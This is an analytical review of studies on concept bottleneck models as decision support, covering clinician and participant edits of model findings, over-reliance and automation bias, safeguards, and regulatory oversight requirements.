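In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two larger experiments with members of the public recruited online in the UK. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Each person saw ten items and received either no support, the model's answer, the answer with six findings, or the answer with six findings that they could switch on and off. The model was wrong about two of the ten items.

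| | Skin photographs | Blackjack | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could edit | 12 clinicians | 52 | 87 | 86 |
| People who edited at least once | 7 (58%) | 23 (44%) | 56 (64%) | 56 (65%) |
| Average edits per person | 7.8 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

In every experiment, at least a third of the people who could edit never did. The clinicians edited in about 32 of 120 readings, and two of them seem to have made almost 60 of the 93 edits.

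### What a count of edits measures

Counting edits could mislead a hospital that wants to check whether its radiologists are supervising the model. In the dermatology experiment, Furby and colleagues classified 48 of the 93 edits as error corrections and 45 as feature adjustments, meaning that the clinician was unsure or was probing how the model would react. Only 14 edits changed the model's diagnosis, and the clinicians reversed 11 of them, moving the finding back close to its original value.

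The even split between error corrections and adjustments is less informative than it looks, because the researchers inferred the purpose of each edit from the slider. They counted an edit as an error correction if the clinician moved the finding once, to within 0.1 of either end, and as an adjustment otherwise. A dermatologist could therefore be counted as adjusting a finding when entering 0.8 out of doubt, and as correcting an error when confidently entering a wrong value. The split also differed between the two groups, since clinicians with heat maps made only 11 edits, all of them adjustments, and those without heat maps made all 48 error corrections.

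Clinicians made fewer edits as the session went on, although the group without heat maps began editing more again towards the end. Furby and colleagues think that the clinicians first explored the model and then edited only when they needed to. They acknowledge that the novelty may also have worn off. Participants also reported giving the model's predictions little weight, so they may have seen little reason to edit.

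The blackjack results give some support to the more favourable explanation. Players made fewer edits over time when the model had read the cards correctly, but kept making about two per move when it had misread them. People can edit less and still supervise well if their remaining edits target the model's errors.

Clinicians who make no edits aren't necessarily supervising the model poorly. The five clinicians who never used a slider diagnosed 78.0% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.6% for the seven who did. A radiologist can notice a wrong finding, disregard the model and write the right diagnosis in the report without correcting the finding on screen.

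A more useful measure is how often people change wrong findings compared with right ones. Bogani and colleagues calculated this for both of their tasks. A hospital could do the same by adding to its normal workload a sample of scans for which senior readers have already settled the findings.

### Whether editing led to better answers

In the dermatology experiment, clinicians and the model together were right 78.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for the model alone. That doesn't show that the model helped the clinicians, because nobody measured how well they did without it. Bogani and colleagues also point out that every clinician could edit the findings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of editing them from the effect of seeing them.

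The clinicians' edits generally made the findings more accurate, but not the model's diagnosis. With one to three edits, the model did about as well as before, and with more it did worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gives weight to different findings than the clinicians do. This is plausible, but correcting only some of the findings can also make a diagnosis worse for other reasons, such as removing an error that had cancelled out another. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

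The experiments with emails and sparrows did include people without support. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Task | No support | Answer only | Answer and findings | Editable findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Letting people edit the findings helped almost no more than just showing them. People who could edit scored only three percentage points higher than the 80% the model would have scored by itself.

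Editing seems to help more than just having the option to edit, at least for sparrows. Participants were right in 88% of cases when they edited something and 79% when they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing works best when people find the task hard but can easily see whether a finding is present. A blurred ultrasound scan makes the task hard, but it also makes a spiculated margin harder to see.

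When the researchers left out people who never edited, accuracy in the group that could edit the sparrow findings rose to 86%, significantly higher than in the group that saw only the model's answer. People who choose to edit may be more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, since leaving out the non-editors made no difference for emails. But motivation may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for everyday emails, and only an experiment that randomly required some people to edit could determine whether it explains the higher accuracy.

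The sparrow experiment also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group were probably more careful than average, so the experiment may understate how much the model helped.

Blackjack is the only one of these tasks in which people edited a model tested on images that differed from its training images. Furby and colleagues trained one model on ordinary cards and another on packs in which the aces and sevens had a different design. On ordinary cards, the first model chose the best move 98.9% of the time and the second 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players chose the best move, excluding the groups with heat maps.

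| Model trained on | No findings shown | Findings shown | Could edit but didn't | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cards | 84.6% | 91.0% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Changed aces and sevens | 78.1% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 84.3% |

Players who edited did better than those who didn't only when the model often misread the cards. This fits the idea that an imperfect reader's corrections help more where the model is less accurate, which is encouraging for a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner. But each group had only about 13 players, and the benefit of editing wasn't statistically significant across the whole experiment. Cards are also much easier to read than medical images.

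### The 42% improvement in diagnosing eye tumours

*A concept-based interpretable model for the diagnosis of choroid neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that distinguishes three kinds of tumour at the back of the eye. The paper reports that the model improved the diagnostic accuracy of less experienced clinicians by 42%, but the 2024 preprint shows that this figure is a relative increase in the F1 score, not in accuracy.

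| Six trainee ophthalmologists | Without the model | With the model | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 38.5% | 54.7% | 16.2 | 42% |
| Accuracy | 51.9% | 65.5% | 13.6 | 26% |

Two senior ophthalmologists were right 91.4% of the time with and without the model.

The doctors saw the ten findings with the highest scores and could adjust those scores. Wu and colleagues don't report whether any of the doctors did, so the improvement could come entirely from reading the findings. The researchers left two months between the two rounds so that the doctors would forget the cases, but there was no comparison group, so some of the gain could still come from practice. All of the patients and doctors came from one hospital in Beijing.

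Even with the model's help, the trainees scored far below the model, which had an F1 score of 91%. When they saw its diagnosis as well as its findings, they often rejected good advice.

Other studies with clinicians were small or measured opinions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies that tested concept-based explanations with clinicians. In the largest, 46 participants across six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven participants used interactive explanations for prostate scans, with positive results for trust and the accuracy of their risk scores, but the group was too small to show how often editing goes wrong.

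### Accepting a wrong finding

A radiologist may rely too much on a concept model by accepting a finding that the image contradicts, or by accepting a wrong diagnosis because the findings behind it look right.

In both experiments by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed only a minority of the wrong findings, 33% for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% of the correct sparrow findings and 9% of the correct email findings. Editing at these rates can make the findings more or less accurate overall, depending on how many were wrong to begin with. The next table applies these rates to the two hypothetical hospitals from the discussion of reader agreement.

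| Findings wrong before editing | After editing, at the sparrow rates | After editing, at the email rates |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | 19% |
| 35% | 27% | 33% |

At the sparrow rates, editing helps once the model gets more than about 13% of the findings wrong, and at the email rates the threshold is about 29%. The calculation treats every edit as final, although some were probably experiments that people undid, and it assumes that people edit at the same rates no matter how often the model is wrong. The email findings were also open to interpretation. When two of the researchers labelled them independently, they agreed on only 74%, compared with 90% for the sparrows.

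Similar evidence comes from a study of medical images, although it did not involve editing. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, an AI system pointed out findings such as an unusually large stomach. When the system missed a finding, readers went along with it 70% of the time. When it raised a false alarm, they followed it 76% of the time. The paper also says they didn't follow false alarms 30% of the time, so at least one of these two figures is wrong.

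Some readers would have made the same mistakes alone, so these percentages overstate the AI's influence. Overall, the system still improved the readers' AUROC from 0.689 to 0.900. Agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%, but some of that agreement was on the AI's errors. A second reader is therefore less likely to catch an error after seeing the same wrong finding.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis because the findings look right

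Checking the findings tests the encoder but not the diagnosis head. In the earlier example of a hospital where cancer is less common, a radiologist could agree with every finding and still see a probability more than twice as high as it should be. The radiologist couldn't detect this error from the list of findings, and checking them carefully may make the radiologist more confident in the wrong probability.

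In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists judged lung nodules with a model that could display scores for named attributes, along with prototypes, which are example images of those attributes. Radiologists did best with both when the model was right, but the combination lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. In those cases, their accuracy with attribute scores alone was about the same as with no explanation. A list of findings may therefore be less persuasive on its own than with example images.

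Furby and colleagues don't report how often the dermatology participants accepted wrong diagnoses, but their other figures allow an estimate. The model was wrong in about 36 of the 120 readings. The clinicians agreed with its first diagnosis in 93 readings and gave the correct diagnosis in 94. With only two possible diagnoses, this implies that they accepted about half of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. (The published figures are inconsistent by one reading.) Without unaided readings for comparison, it is unclear how many of those mistakes the model caused.

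The sparrow experiment gives a better comparison. Its published percentages imply that, on the photographs the model got wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without support, about 55% with the model's answer alone, about 50% with findings, and 60% with editable findings. These differences are in the direction expected from over-reliance, but they weren't statistically significant.

Two earlier experiments with clinicians found larger effects, though neither used editable findings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized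 Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases with X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps that should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower.

Wrong findings can also make people reject a correct diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could see but not edit the findings seemed less likely to follow the model's correct answer as the number of wrong findings rose. People who could edit them didn't show this pattern. The evidence is limited because each photograph had at most two wrong findings, but it suggests that a radiologist who can fix an obvious error may be less inclined to dismiss everything else, a benefit that simulated corrections can't measure.

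### Editing until the model agrees

A clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can also edit the findings to make the model output that diagnosis. Suppose the encoder in the first breast ultrasound model now gives probabilities of 0.9 for a spiculated margin, 0.3 for non-parallel orientation and 0.5 for shadowing. A radiologist who believes the lump is benign edits these findings one at a time.

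| Edit | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Shadowing set to absent | 0.63 |
| Orientation set to parallel | 0.56 |
| Spiculated margin set to absent | 0.12 |

Suppose a radiologist edits the findings until the model's probability for a diagnosis falls from 72% to 12%. Each edit might be defensible if the image is unclear. But the radiologist keeps editing while the probability is high and stops when it is low, so the doubtful findings are all decided in the way that lowers it. The final 12% looks like a second opinion, although it mostly repeats the radiologist's own. If the software saves only the final values, a colleague who reads the record later can't tell that the model began at 72%.

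When Blackjack players edited the findings, their moves matched the model's first suggestion 77% of the time and its final suggestion 83% of the time. Furby and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of trust, but the players may instead have adjusted the findings until the model suggested the move they already wanted. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues asked participants for their own answer before showing them the model's, so it is unknown how often participants did this in either study.

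The measure of overall agreement has a related problem, because it counts the clinician as agreeing with the model if their diagnosis matches any suggestion it made before or after the edits. The skin photographs had only two possible diagnoses, so once an edit had switched the model from one to the other, the clinician was certain to agree with one of its suggestions.

### Safeguards against over-reliance

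The most obvious safeguard is for clinicians to record their own reading before they see the model's. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors did this for chest X-rays, then looked at the AI's heat maps and gave a final diagnosis. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians first predicted on their own whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw the model's prediction and explanation.

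Recording clinicians' answers before they see the AI makes over-reliance visible, because it shows which answers they later changed. The two studies don't establish whether it also reduces over-reliance, because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI immediately. It could make the opposite problem worse, since people who have committed to a diagnosis may be more tempted to edit the findings to match it.

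For a concept model, recording the findings first and hiding the diagnosis until the clinician has finished editing would make more sense. The clinician then couldn't watch the probability and stop at a convenient point. But this would also prevent probing, and nearly half of the dermatology edits may have been probes. One compromise would be to save the first set of corrections and then allow experiments in a separate copy. Both interfaces in the editing experiments updated the answer immediately, so the experiments didn't test whether hiding it helps.

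Showing the findings may itself be a modest safeguard. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its findings were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The difference was barely statistically significant, though, and the sparrow experiment didn't reproduce it. Seeing the findings also doesn't seem to guarantee that people can predict what the model will do with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people given eight concepts predicted a model's output correctly 65% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% for people given example images.

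Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't set a limit on over-reliance or prescribe a test for it. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

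### The time that editing takes

Neither of the editing papers measured time as a main outcome, so the effort of editing has to be estimated. The number of edits is a poor guide because most of the work is checking the findings. Participants in the sparrow experiment made about one edit per photograph but had six findings to check. The dermatology model had 22 findings, and the eye-tumour model had 103, although its interface displayed only the top ten.

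In the fetal ultrasound study, AI support shortened reading by an average of 17 seconds per image, but the readers weren't correcting a concept model. If a radiologist needed four seconds to check each finding, checking six would take 24 seconds and cancel a saving of that size, while checking two would take eight.
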